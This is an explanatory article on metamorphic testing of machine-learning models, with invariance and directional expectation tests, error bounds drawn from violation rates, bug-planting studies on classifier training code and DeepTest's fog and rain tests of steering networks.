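# Invariance and directional expectation tests for machine-learning models

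## Testing a model when the right answer is unknown

An invariance test changes the input to a machine-learning model in a way that should not affect the output, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the output in a predictable way, such as lowering a score or switching a label, and checks that it does. Both are forms of metamorphic testing, which software engineers have developed since the late 1990s for programs whose output is hard to check. Many machine-learning models have output that is hard to check, although the usual way of measuring them tends to make this easy to miss.

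### What held-out accuracy measures

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. A sentiment classifier, for instance, sorts text into positive, negative and neutral. To build one, a developer might collect several thousand tweets, pay people to label each one with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for what makes a tweet negative, and the finished model seldom contains one that a person could read.

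To find out how well the model works, the developer sets aside some of the labelled tweets before training. After training, the model classifies these held-out tweets, and the share of its outputs that match the labels is its held-out accuracy. If 930 out of 1,000 match, the accuracy is 93%. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) call held-out accuracy a useful indicator but argue that it often overestimates how well a language model will perform in real use.

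One reason is that the held-out tweets come from the same collection as the training tweets, so the test lacks whatever the collection lacks. If the developer gathered only well-spelled tweets about airlines, the 93% doesn't measure how the model handles tweets full of typing errors or tweets about hotels.

A model can also give right answers for wrong reasons. Suppose a storm closed Denver's airport while the developer was collecting tweets, so most of those containing the word "Denver" are complaints. Training may then produce a classifier that treats "Denver" as a sign of anger. The held-out tweets date from the same weeks, so the shortcut works nearly every time there too and raises the measured accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that held-out sets often contain the same biases as the training data, and that a developer cannot tell from a single number where the model fails or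 what to repair.

### The oracle problem

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, regards labelled data as the most natural basis for a test, but finds that it works poorly for large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Their output can shift with small changes of phrasing, and their failures can be rare and subtle, so testers often need millions of inputs to be confident in a model. Few organisations can pay for that many labels. A team that builds on a ready-made model usually has no labelled data, since it needed none for training. On open-ended tasks, two careful labellers may also disagree about what a correct output looks like.

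Software engineers faced the same difficulty decades earlier and have terms for it. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct, such as a human label or a trusted older program that does the same job. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. The oracle problem covers two cases, according to *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* by Liu, Kuo and colleagues: no oracle exists for the inputs one wants to test, or one exists but takes too many resources to use.

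Some answers are impractical to check. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field, give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. To be sure of its answer, a tester would have to compare it with every other possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of points in the network. In other cases, people write a program to learn an answer they don't know. Murphy (2008), in *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications*, a thesis proposal, cites the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker on such programs and includes machine-learning software among them.

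A tester can catch some faults, such as crashes, without knowing the right answer. But a classifier that mistakes a furious tweet for a cheerful one does not crash, and its output looks just like a correct one.

### Comparing two outputs

Metamorphic testing avoids part of the problem by running the program more than once and comparing the results. The standard example is a program that computes the sine function. Few people know the value of sin(1.234), so few can tell whether the program's output is correct. But they may know that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. (On a circle of radius 1, the sine is the height of the point at angle x, and the point at angle π − x is its mirror image at the same height.) The tester can therefore run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234, which is about 1.9076. If the results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault, and the tester can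 detect it without knowing either correct value.

The parts of this procedure have names that are used throughout the subject. The number 1.234 is the source input, π − 1.234 is the follow-up input, and subtracting from π is the transformation. The property that connects the two inputs and their two outputs is a metamorphic relation, and a pair of runs that breaks it is a violation.

A relation of this sort can't detect every error. If a programmer mixed up two functions and the program returned the cosine, the outputs would be about 0.3305 and −0.3305 instead of equal, and the test would catch the mistake. But a program that returned half the sine would pass every time. As Murphy notes, both outputs can be wrong even though they stand in the expected relation. Barr and colleagues therefore class metamorphic relations as a source of partial oracles, which can settle some questions about a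 program but not others.

Testers can catch more faults by using several diverse relations. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues reports an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six diverse relations revealed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could have revealed. This result is encouraging for conventional software but may not carry over to a trained model, whose errors need not come from mistakes in the code.

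The relation can also be an inequality. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to a search engine, where nobody knows how many pages a query should return. Adding a second keyword should not increase the number. A search for "metamorphic" gave about 4.2 million results and one for "metamorphic testing" gave 8,380, so the relation held. If the second count had been larger, at least one of the counts would have been wrong.

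Both kinds of test can be used on the sentiment classifier. For the tweet "My flight from Denver was three hours late," an invariance test replaces "Denver" with "Boston" and checks that the label stays the same. The tester doesn't need to decide whether the tweet is negative or neutral, because the city should not affect its sentiment. A classifier that has learned to associate "Denver" with negative sentiment may well label the first version negative and the second neutral, which would reveal a fault that testing on the held-out tweets missed.

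For a directional expectation test, the tester adds a sentence such as "You are lame." to the end of a tweet addressed to an airline. The classifier's score must not become more positive. Again, the tester does not need to know the correct score. An unchanged score passes, which is reasonable because a tweet already at the bottom of the scale cannot score lower.

The same pair of sentences can sometimes be used for either an invariance test or a directional expectation test. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, uses "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" as a source and a follow-up input that should receive the same label. If the classifier returns a score instead of a label, a tester could more usefully require that the score not go down, since "excellent" is stronger praise. Both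 tests depend on someone's judgment of what the words mean. If that judgment is wrong for a particular sentence, as it might be when a test changes the city named in a joke that depends on it, the test raises a false alarm.

### Where the method and its names came from

Programmers used checks of this kind before the method had a name. Segura and colleagues mention earlier work that tested numerical programs against identities, for example by splitting an input x into two parts and checking that their outputs add up to the output for x. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) named the method in *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The report extended the idea from identities to relations of any type, and directional tests depend on that extension.

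Testers learned from tests that failed but threw away the ones that passed, which the report's three authors saw as a waste. They proposed using the passed tests to build new ones. For example, after a program correctly finds an entry in a sorted list, they have it look up the entries on either side, because a common mistake in such programs is to skip an entry next to the point where the list is split in two. Their approach assumes that the program still contains errors and aims each new test at a likely one.

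In their last example, a program solves a small system of linear equations correctly, as anyone can confirm by substituting the solution back into the equations. The tester then swaps two of the equations, which cannot affect the solution, and the program reports that no solution exists. The step that chooses which equation to work on next has a wrong starting value, but this did no harm with the original order. Today this would be called an invariance test, and it found a fault that an oracle had missed.

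The 1998 report does not use the sine function, which is now the usual introduction to the subject. It notes that its method works without an oracle and calls this particularly interesting, but the oracle problem is not its main theme. According to the 2018 review, testers soon came to see working without an oracle as the method's main attraction. The review also collects evidence that the method finds faults other methods miss. Metamorphic testing found new faults in three of the seven Siemens programs, a small set that researchers had used for about twenty years to compare testing techniques. A single simple relation exposed more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers (programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run). An earlier group had tested compilers with other relations and found two faults, so much evidently depends on the choice of relation.

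Around 2008, researchers at Columbia University began applying the method to machine learning. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008) classifies changes to a program's input data that should either leave the output the same or make the new output easy to predict from the old one. Xie, Ho and colleagues, including Chen, then applied the method to classifiers in *Application of Metamorphic Testing to Supervised Classifiers* (2010) and *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (2011). Much of this early work aimed to find mistakes in the code. Murphy reasoned that a proof about a learning algorithm does not guarantee that a programmer has implemented it correctly. The Denver shortcut is a different kind of fault because it lies in what the model learned from its data, and can occur even if the code is correct.

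In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the names "invariance test" and "directional expectation test" for tests of language models, and credited metamorphic testing as the inspiration. Later authors treat the connection as settled. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), for instance, presents both test types as applications of the metamorphic idea, in which the tester compares two outputs without judging whether either is correct. Zheng and colleagues find few studies that combine metamorphic testing with large language models before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and a steep rise after 2024.

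### Adversarial attacks and labelled benchmarks

An adversarial attack resembles an invariance test because both look for a change that should not affect the model's output but does. An attacker searches for that change by trying one alteration after another on the same input, often guided by the model's responses, until one makes the model fail. A tester typically chooses the transformation beforehand, applies it to many inputs and reports the violation rate, which is the number of violations divided by the number of tests.

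A successful attack proves that a bad input exists, which matters a great deal if someone hostile may look for it, but it gives little idea of how often ordinary users will run into trouble. A violation rate gives a better idea of this when the transformation resembles something users do, such as making typing errors, but a low rate does not rule out a rare and very bad case. The two approaches overlap, because Segura and colleagues describe an automated form of metamorphic testing that is already a simple search: it generates random inputs until it finds a violation or runs out of time.

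An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Terragni objects that existing language benchmarks rarely match the setting in which a company uses its model. Metamorphic tests need no labels, so they can run on whatever text that setting produces. Murphy proposed as early as 2008 running them inside deployed software, on the inputs that users supply. Someone has to write the relation, but it can then check any number of inputs.

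Because these tests don't need the right answer, they don't directly measure correctness. A classifier that labelled every tweet "positive" with the same score would never violate the city test. It would also pass the "You are lame." test, since its score never rises. But it would get half the tweets wrong on a labelled benchmark with equal numbers of positive and negative tweets.

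## How a metamorphic relation is defined, run and read

A pass proves little, as the always-positive classifier shows. A violation proves more, but how much depends on assumptions that testers often leave unstated. Both follow from the form of a metamorphic relation.

### The form of a relation

Let f be the correct function for a task, meaning the function that gives every input its right output, and let x₁, …, xₙ be two or more inputs. A metamorphic relation is then an implication:

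Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) calls Rᵢ the input relation and Rₒ the output relation. If the inputs satisfy Rᵢ, the correct outputs must satisfy Rₒ. In the city test, the input relation is that x₂ is the same tweet as x₁ with a different city, and the output relation is f(x₁) = f(x₂). A directional expectation test has a different output relation, such as f(x₂) ≠ f(x₁) for labels or f(x₂) ≤ f(x₁) for scores.

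A metamorphic relation is a property of f, the correct function that the program is meant to implement. In the procedure described in the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues, the tester works out the relation for f, puts the program in place of f, and checks whether the relation still holds. For a sentiment classifier, f gives each text the label that a careful reader would choose. Nobody can write f down in full, but the tester only needs to know one property of it.

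A relation can involve more than two inputs. For example, some programs judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If sentence A implies B and B implies C, such a program must not report that A contradicts C. This is one of 191 relations for language tasks that Cho and colleagues collected from 44 papers.

Chen and colleagues also allow the follow-up input to depend on the output for the source input. Suppose a program returns a shortest path from a to b that runs through c. The distances from a to c and from c to b must then add up to the distance the program returned, but the tester can't choose c until the program has run once. Their 1998 report applies this relation to a faulty program that replaces the best distance found so far with the newest one, even when the newest is longer. The program returned a path of length 34. Running it on the two parts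 of the path, and on the whole path in reverse, exposed the fault. Only seven of the 191 language relations need this wider definition.

Some useful checks are not metamorphic tests. The sine of any number lies between −1 and 1, so an output of 1.3 reveals a fault, but this check involves only one input. Comparing two programs' outputs for the same input is not a metamorphic test either, because the input doesn't change.

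A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of the correct function. It follows logically from what the function is, so a program that lacks it is incorrect. A program that has it may still be incorrect, unless the property is also sufficient, meaning that only correct programs have it. For example, since (−x)² = x² for every x, a program that squares numbers must return the same output for 5 and −5. A program that returned the absolute value of every number would also satisfy this relation, although it would return 5 for both inputs instead of 25. Adding relations rules out more wrong programs, but Chen and colleagues point out that even a complete set of relations might not amount to a test oracle.

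### Running the test

The tester first has to state the relation. In conventional software, the relation normally comes from the specification, and Liu and colleagues warn that mistakes there make the method less effective. A trained classifier seldom has a specification that covers details such as city names or insults, so the tester relies on knowledge of the task.

The tester next chooses the source inputs. Segura and colleagues found that 57% of the source inputs in earlier studies were random and 34% came from existing test collections. Random numbers suit a program that computes sines, but a sentiment classifier needs text that people might write, so sampling real tweets would be more sensible. The resulting violation rate applies only to the kind of input tested.

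Segura and colleagues note that a relation may also have preconditions. Swapping the start and end of a route leaves the shortest distance unchanged only if every road runs both ways, and the city test applies only to tweets that name a city.

The tester then applies the transformation to each source input and should change nothing else. For example, a language model receives instructions along with the text, and Cho and colleagues use the same instructions in both runs. If the instructions also changed, either change could cause a difference in output.

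The model processes both inputs, and a script compares the outputs. If the outputs are labels, the script only has to check whether they match. Models that answer in free text or vary from run to run need a tolerance or a more elaborate comparison. The count should exclude pairs that don't satisfy the input relation. Such a pair can't violate the metamorphic relation, because an implication with a false premise is always true, but recording it as a pass would be misleading. If 200 of 1,200 tweets name no city and the other 1,000 give 120 violations, the violation rate is 12%. Including the 200 would lower it to 10% without any change in the model.

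Finally, someone looks at the violations. In one that Cho and colleagues found, GPT-4 had to classify whether a statement about a man performing followed from a description of him playing. It classified the statement as "neutral", meaning that it neither followed from the description nor contradicted it. After the input was paraphrased, GPT-4 classified the statement as following from the description. A person who read the pair could tell that the second output was wrong, because the man might have been playing at home.

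### What a violation proves

When a conventional program violates a relation, Liu and colleagues conclude that the program is faulty. That conclusion adds little for a classifier with 93% accuracy, which is already known to misclassify some tweets. The number of violations is more informative because it sets a minimum on the number of errors.

If the model's outputs for the source input and the follow-up input differ, at least one is wrong. This assumes that each input has exactly one correct label and that the transformation is valid, meaning that both inputs share that label. A model that labelled both correctly would therefore give the same output for each. The comparison can't show which output is wrong, and both may be, as when a classifier labels a furious tweet "positive" and its follow-up "neutral".

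Now suppose a tester runs N pairs, with a new source input for each, and finds V violations. Let S be the number of wrong source outputs and F the number of wrong follow-up outputs. Every violation contains at least one wrong output, and no output belongs to more than one pair, so

S + F ≥ V.

Dividing by N gives the same result in rates:

source error rate + follow-up error rate ≥ violation rate.

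If the city test produces 120 violations in 1,000 pairs, at least 120 of the 2,000 outputs are wrong. The tester therefore knows, without labelling any tweets, that the average error rate over the two sets of inputs is at least 6%, or half the violation rate.

Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from a similar observation about several classifiers that work on the same input. If their predictions break a logical rule, for example by putting an item into two mutually exclusive categories, at least one classifier is wrong. A broken rule alone gives only a minimum number of errors, but their method estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points on four data sets. To do this, they also assumed that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree. That may be reasonable for classifiers that make different mistakes, but less so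 for a metamorphic test, which usually compares a model with itself.

The true number of errors can be far above the minimum. Suppose that one output is wrong in 110 of the 120 violations, and that both are wrong in different ways in the other ten. Suppose also that the model gave the same wrong label twice in 80 of the pairs that passed. The model has then made 110 + 20 + 160 = 290 errors in 2,000 outputs, an error rate of 14.5%. More than half of these errors are in pairs that passed.

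The bound also doesn't show whether the errors are on the original or the altered tweets. The model would produce the same 120 violations if it got every original tweet right and 12% of the altered ones wrong, or the reverse. This may not matter much for the city test, because both versions are ordinary tweets. But if the transformation adds typing errors, a developer would want to know whether the model fails on clean text.

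Suppose we estimate from an earlier labelled sample that the classifier gets 7% of tweets like these wrong. Then at least 12% − 7% = 5% of the follow-up outputs must be wrong. At most 7% + 12% = 19% can be, because a follow-up output is wrong only where the source output is also wrong (7%) or the pair is a violation (12%).

These figures describe the 1,000 pairs in the test. If the tester drew the tweets at random from a much larger collection, the violation rate for the whole collection is probably between about 10% and 14%. The minimum average error rate would then be between about 5% and 7%.

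### Counting questions, pairs and outputs

Halving the violation rate gives the minimum error rate only when each test has two outputs. Many studies make several follow-up inputs from one source input and report one result for the whole group. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about medical images, counts a yes-or-no question as a flip if at least one paraphrase changes the answer. Suppose a tester asks 1,000 such questions in six wordings each and finds 120 flips. Each flip means that at least one of the six outputs is wrong, so at least 120 of the 6,000 outputs are wrong. The minimum error rate is therefore 2%, whereas halving the 12% flip rate would give 6%.

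The tester could instead compare every pair of wordings and report the share of pairs whose outputs disagree. Halving is then correct again, because each output takes part in the same number of comparisons. *PSF-Med* computed both rates for 500 questions and found that they were closely correlated (r = 0.94) and ranked the models in the same order. The method of counting therefore mattered little for choosing between models, but it matters a lot for converting the published rate into a minimum number of errors.

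Disagreement within a group also limits how often a model can be right in every wording, because differing labels can't all be correct. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separately reports the share of questions answered correctly in every wording and the share on which the paraphrases produce at least two different labels. If the second share is 12%, the first is at most 88%. It may be much lower, because the model may give the same wrong answer to every wording of some of the remaining questions.

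### Why a pass puts no ceiling on errors

A violation rate of 12% means an average error rate of at least 6%, but a model with no violations can still have a high error rate. The always-positive classifier passes every possible invariance test, however many of its labels are wrong. With ten equally common labels, a constant classifier would be wrong nine times out of ten. We therefore can't derive a maximum error rate from a low violation rate on invariance tests without further information about the model.

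A directional expectation test on the same tweets can reveal this classifier's errors. The tester takes the clearly positive and clearly negative tweets and reverses their meaning, so that "My flight was three hours late" becomes "My flight was right on time." The label must now switch between positive and negative. The constant classifier never switches, so it violates the relation on every pair. The earlier argument still applies, except that the correct labels now differ, so two identical outputs can't both be right. With 1,000 violations in 1,000 pairs, at least half of the 2,000 outputs are wrong. In this case exactly half are wrong, because each pair contains exactly one positive tweet.

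The test has to require a change, which the "You are lame." test does not.

Passing the switch test doesn't establish correctness either. If a developer accidentally swapped the label names, the classifier would call every positive tweet negative and every negative tweet positive. Its label would still stay the same when the city changes and switch when the meaning is reversed, so it would pass both tests while mislabeling every one of these tweets. The "You are lame." test could catch the error, because the insult would raise the classifier's score instead of lowering it. Each added relation rules out another kind of wrong classifier, and ruling out this one requires a relation that specifies which way the output should move.

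Tests can also miss errors in less contrived cases. The city test removes the word "Denver", so it can expose a classifier that relies on that word. Replacing "three hours" with "four hours" leaves "Denver" in both versions, so the classifier will probably make the same mistake twice. Liu and colleagues cite a similar recommendation for conventional software, that a good relation should make the program run very differently on the two inputs. When Cho and colleagues compared their tests with human labels, about 27% of the tests passed although the source output was wrong. They suggest that when the source output is wrong, the follow-up output is often wrong in a similar way.

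A language model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error. The model answers a question once by choosing the most likely next word at each step, then 15 more times with some randomness in the choice of words. The error is self-consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and mean the same thing. This is not a metamorphic test, because the question never changes, but it shows why stable output, even over many runs, is weak evidence of correctness.

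Chen and colleagues note that a tester who finds no violations still can't conclude that the program satisfies the relation for all inputs. For some conventional programs, researchers have proved mathematically that the relation always holds. The review gives the example of a program that should satisfy f(k × x) = k × f(x) for every nonzero whole number k. Even with a proof that it does, the program might return twice the right value everywhere. But if someone also confirms that its output for 2 is correct, its outputs for 4, 6, 8 and all other nonzero multiples of 2 must be correct too. Tests on a sample of tweets don't provide such a proof, so a classifier may pass all of them and fail on the next tweet.

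### When the minimum is too high

The minimum of 120 errors rests on the two assumptions about labels, and either can be false.

If an invalid transformation changes the correct answer, a perfect model will give different outputs for the two inputs and the test will record a violation. Cho and colleagues found a misspelling test that turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model could reasonably fail to interpret.

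The bound needs a correction for these cases. If u is the share of pairs whose correct labels differ although the test assumes that they are the same, then

source error rate + follow-up error rate ≥ violation rate − u.

With a violation rate of 12% and u at 5%, the lower bound on the average error rate is 3.5% instead of 6%. If u is 12% or more, a perfect classifier could have produced all the violations, so they don't show that the model made any errors. Invalid transformations can also hide errors. If the correct labels differ and the model gives both inputs the same label, at least one of its outputs must be wrong, but an invariance test counts the pair as a pass.

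A tester who doesn't know u can check a sample of the violations by hand. Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations and judged 62% of them genuine on average. If the same share of the city test's 120 violations were genuine, there would be about 74 genuine violations and the minimum error rate would fall to 3.7%. But their sample took equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, and the share of genuine violations varied between combinations. For a sentiment classifier, a random sample of its own violations would give a better estimate than the 62%.

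The bound can also fail when every transformation is valid, because an input may have more than one acceptable answer. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I might answer "son" to one wording of the question and "successor" to another. Both answers are correct, so the violation is a false alarm. Zheng and colleagues regard this as a general difficulty with language models, since tasks such as summarisation and conversation seldom have a single right output.

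In such cases the tester can weaken the output relation from "the same answer" to "answers that can both be true". "Son" and "successor" would then pass, while "son" and "brother" would still count as a violation, since no one can be both to the same man. If the comparison is accurate, every violation contains at least one wrong answer, so the minimum still holds. The weaker relation will miss some errors that strict equality would have caught. For example, if the answer changes from "successor" to "cousin", the second answer is false but doesn't contradict the first.

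## Invariance tests, from training code to driving systems

A classifier may mislabel a photograph because of its training data or because of a bug in the program that trained it. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, observe that developers nearly always blame the data and look for more, which doesn't help if the program has a bug. One wrong label isn't enough to identify the cause, because nobody expects a classifier to be right every time. Invariance tests sometimes can identify it, because testers can apply them to the training program as well as to the finished model.

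To test a training program, the tester usually changes the training data, trains a second model and compares it with the first, but a finished model can be tested by changing only the input, as in the city test. The relations for a training program follow from the mathematics of the algorithm, so a tester can sometimes prove them, whereas those for a finished model rest on a judgment about the task.

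### Relations that follow from the algorithm

K-nearest-neighbours is the easiest algorithm to reason about. It stores the training examples, each a row of numbers (its features) with a class. To classify a new example, it finds the k stored examples closest to it and picks the most common class among them. The distance between two examples is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their features. Because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, moving the third feature to the front in both the training data and the new example leaves every distance, and therefore every prediction, the same.

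Xie and colleagues drew up eleven relations and worked out which of them this algorithm must satisfy. They did the same for naive Bayes, which estimates how common each class is and how its features are distributed, then picks the most probable class for the new example. One relation multiplies features by a nonzero number and adds a constant. If this happens to every feature, all distances change by the same factor and the nearest neighbours stay the same. As stated, the relation also allows changing only some features, which their proof for k-nearest-neighbours does not cover. Converting heights from metres to millimetres while leaving widths in metres would make height dominate the distance, and the neighbours could change unless the program rescales each feature first.

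A test that renames the classes can fail when there is a tie. Suppose k is 3 and the three neighbours come from three different classes. The program has to choose one, and if it takes the first in its list, the new names can change which class comes first and therefore the prediction.

Removing a class that the program did not predict can also change the prediction. Suppose k is 7 and the neighbours are three As, two Bs and two Cs, so the prediction is A. If the Bs are removed, the next two nearest examples replace them. If both are Cs, C wins by four votes to three. Xie and colleagues show that the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same only if the predicted class had more than half of the votes.

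A support vector machine draws a boundary between classes. Its training procedure uses the features only through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are. Dwarakanath and colleagues base their proofs on this, since a change that leaves every kernel value the same must leave the trained classifier the same. The RBF kernel, for example, is

K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²),

where γ is a fixed positive number. Adding the same constant to every feature has no effect on it, because the constant cancels in x − y. The linear kernel multiplies the features of x by those of y and adds up the products, so its values do change. Dwarakanath and colleagues use this relation only for the RBF kernel, but it holds for the linear kernel too. The extra terms add up to zero in the training calculation, and the fixed number that the classifier adds to every score adjusts to offset the rest.

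Another relation is specific to the linear kernel and needs no retraining. Let D(x) be the classifier's score for an image x, and let 2x and 3x be the image with its pixel values doubled and tripled. Then D(3x) − D(2x) = D(2x) − D(x), because adding x to the input always changes the score by the same amount.

The table shows which relations must hold for a correct program, ignoring rounding errors. It applies when the tester makes the same change to the features of the training data and the new example.

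| Change | k-nearest-neighbours | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reorder the training examples | Yes, except for ties | Yes | Yes |
| Add one constant to every feature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rename the classes | Yes, except for ties | Yes, except for ties | Yes for two classes, except for ties |

Deep neural networks rarely satisfy such relations exactly. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, so a change in the data can lead to different final weights. Dwarakanath and colleagues swap the red, green and blue values of every image. The network's first layer multiplies each colour by its own weight and adds up the results, so swapping those weights in the same way would leave the outputs unchanged. Training may not find these swapped weights, so the tester can only require that networks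 trained on the original and swapped images perform about equally well.

### Planting bugs to see which ones the tests catch

Xie and colleagues first tried their relations on Weka, a popular open-source machine-learning package, using random data with four features and three classes. The k-nearest-neighbours program passed every relation required of it, but the naive Bayes program did not. One reason was that Weka rounds each value to a multiple of the average gap between the values in the training data. If the training values are 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, the average gap is 2.67. Adding 1 to all of them happens to leave their rounded values unchanged. But a new example with the value 6, which Weka rounds to 5.33, becomes 7, which it rounds to 8. The new example has therefore moved relative to the training data, although the tester added the same amount to every value.

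Weka also adds one to the count of every class, so even a class with no training examples gets some probability. Xie and colleagues list this as a defect and suggest making it optional. But statisticians often make this adjustment on purpose, so the violation shows a departure from the textbook algorithm, not necessarily a mistake.

They measured how many bugs the relations could catch by using a tool to make small random changes to Weka's source code, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another. The relations caught 19 of 24 planted bugs in k-nearest-neighbours and 20 of 26 in naive Bayes. Seven of the eleven missed bugs could not have affected the output in these tests, and without them the relations caught about 91% for each algorithm. No single relation was enough; for example, multiplying features and adding a constant exposed 18 of the naive Bayes bugs but none of those in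 k-nearest-neighbours.

Ordinary evaluation can miss bugs. One planted bug made the program keep only the last squared difference between features instead of adding them all up. On the easiest of three kinds of labelled data, the faulty program had an error rate of 1.55%, against 0.06% for the correct one. A developer who saw only the 1.55% would probably have been pleased. Reordering the features changed the prediction in about 8% of the tests, and adding a feature with the same value for every example changed it in 27%. If the new feature comes last, the faulty program computes a distance of zero between any two examples. Another bug left the error rates unchanged on all three kinds of data, but the relations caught it too.

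Dwarakanath and colleagues reported that their relations caught 20 of 28 planted bugs, or 71%. Twelve of the 28 were in a support vector machine that recognises handwritten digits, and the relations caught all of them. But the researchers had counted six bugs twice, once for each kernel, and all six made the program read the label from the wrong column of the data file. Reordering the columns is almost bound to expose such a bug. Neither reordering the training examples nor scaling the test images exposed any of them. If we count each bug once, the relations caught 14 of 22, or 64%.

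The other 16 bugs, which are more informative, were in a program that trains a ResNet, a type of deep network, to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. Besides swapping the colours, the researchers turned or mirrored all of the images. They couldn't shuffle the pixels freely, because this type of network relies on neighbouring pixels staying together, as they do when an image is turned or mirrored. They trained a network on each version of the data and compared the test losses, which measure how far a network's predictions are from the correct labels. They reported a bug if the standard deviation of the losses went above 9 at any point in training. With the correct program, it had stayed below 5.

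Two more relations were exact and needed no retraining. The program first normalizes each image by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation. Normalizing the image beforehand, or multiplying every pixel by a positive constant, must therefore leave the result unchanged.

Together the four relations caught eight of the 16 bugs. They missed all four that altered the network's architecture, including one that gave it more adjustable weights than intended. These misses are understandable, because a network with the wrong architecture can still learn about equally well from either order of colours. The relations also missed four of the other 12 bugs, which affected the training files, the loss, the learning schedule or the separation of training from testing.

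The tests also took a lot of computing time. One training run took about ten hours even with a tenth of the usual data, and the study needed 392 runs. The researchers fixed the random seed so that repeated runs would match, but results still varied on the graphics processor, so they ran everything on an ordinary processor.

A violation proves that the code has a bug only if the relation is exact for that algorithm. In *An Experimental Study on Applying Metamorphic Testing in Machine Learning Applications*, Santos, Silveira and colleagues applied the eleven relations to a k-nearest-neighbours program that classifies breast masses as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. Nine relations left all 569 diagnoses unchanged. Copying the examples of the class that the program had not predicted, under a new class name, changed 83 diagnoses. Removing half of the examples of that class changed 38.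 Santos and colleagues took these changes as a sign of a possible fault in the classifier, which they thought was too sensitive to the number of training examples.

But Xie and colleagues had listed both relations among those that a correct program may violate. Suppose the five nearest neighbours, in order of distance, are B, B, A, A and A, so A wins. After the copying, the nearest five are the two Bs, their two copies and one A, so A loses.

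The 38 changes are harder to excuse. With two classes and an odd number of neighbours (k), removing examples of the losing class can't take a vote away from the winner. If k was odd, the changes probably come from a mistake in the program or the test.

### How far a change may go

A test of a training program can safely turn every image upside down. The 6s and 9s swap shapes, but the program learns the new shapes with their old labels. A trained model has already learned the original shapes, so if the tester shows it a single upside-down 6, "9" is the right answer, and an invariance test would wrongly count it as an error.

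An invariance test for a finished model therefore needs a range as well as a type of change. Let T be a set of transformations, such as all rotations by a whole number of degrees from −15° to 15°. A model M is invariant over T for the input x if

M(t(x)) = M(x) for every t in T.

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, Liao (2024) notes that a full test would have to cover every possible input, which is impossible. The tester instead samples images and steps through the range. A model that passes at 3° and 6° will probably also pass at 4°, but the tester hasn't checked that angle.

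The range of rotations should end before the correct answer changes, and this point depends on the image. A handwritten 0 is still a 0 upside down, but a 1 with a long upstroke may start to look like a 7 after a small turn. A tester who wants one range for all digits has to base it on the digit that tolerates the least rotation or accept some false alarms.

A change can also destroy information the model needs. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the tester adds 100 to each, everything above 155 turns white. Thick enough fog hides the road altogether. The road still bends the same way, but no driver could tell from the picture, so it would be unreasonable to blame the model's vision for a wrong steering angle.

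Whether a model's output should stay the same after a change also depends on the task. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring a photograph of a road turns a left bend into a right one. In Liao's example, a surveillance system should recognise a person at any size in the picture, whereas a model that grades vegetables by size must not ignore it.

### Steering in fog and rain

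Driving systems are an obvious use for such tests, since nobody can photograph every road in every kind of weather. *DeepTest* (2017) tested three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition held by the online-education company Udacity. The networks use camera images to steer by up to 25° to either side. *DeepTest* changed the images' brightness and contrast, blurred, shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated them, and added fog and rain. Rotations went from 3° to 30° in steps of 3°.

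The obvious relation is that the steering angle should stay the same. DeepTest rejects this as too strict, because a car can safely follow slightly different angles. It uses a tolerance based on how well the network steers on the original images:

(human's angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × (mean squared error on the original images).

The human's angle is the one recorded for the original image, and the tester chooses λ. This version loses one advantage of metamorphic testing, because it needs a correct answer for every source input. It also makes the tolerance larger for a network that already steers badly.

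DeepTest's main results use λ = 5. It gives an error of 0.06 for one of the networks, on a scale where 1 stands for 25°. If this is a mean squared error, as DeepTest calls it, the network may steer almost 14° away from the human's angle before the test reports a violation. The number of violations depends heavily on this choice:

| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Combined changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
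| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

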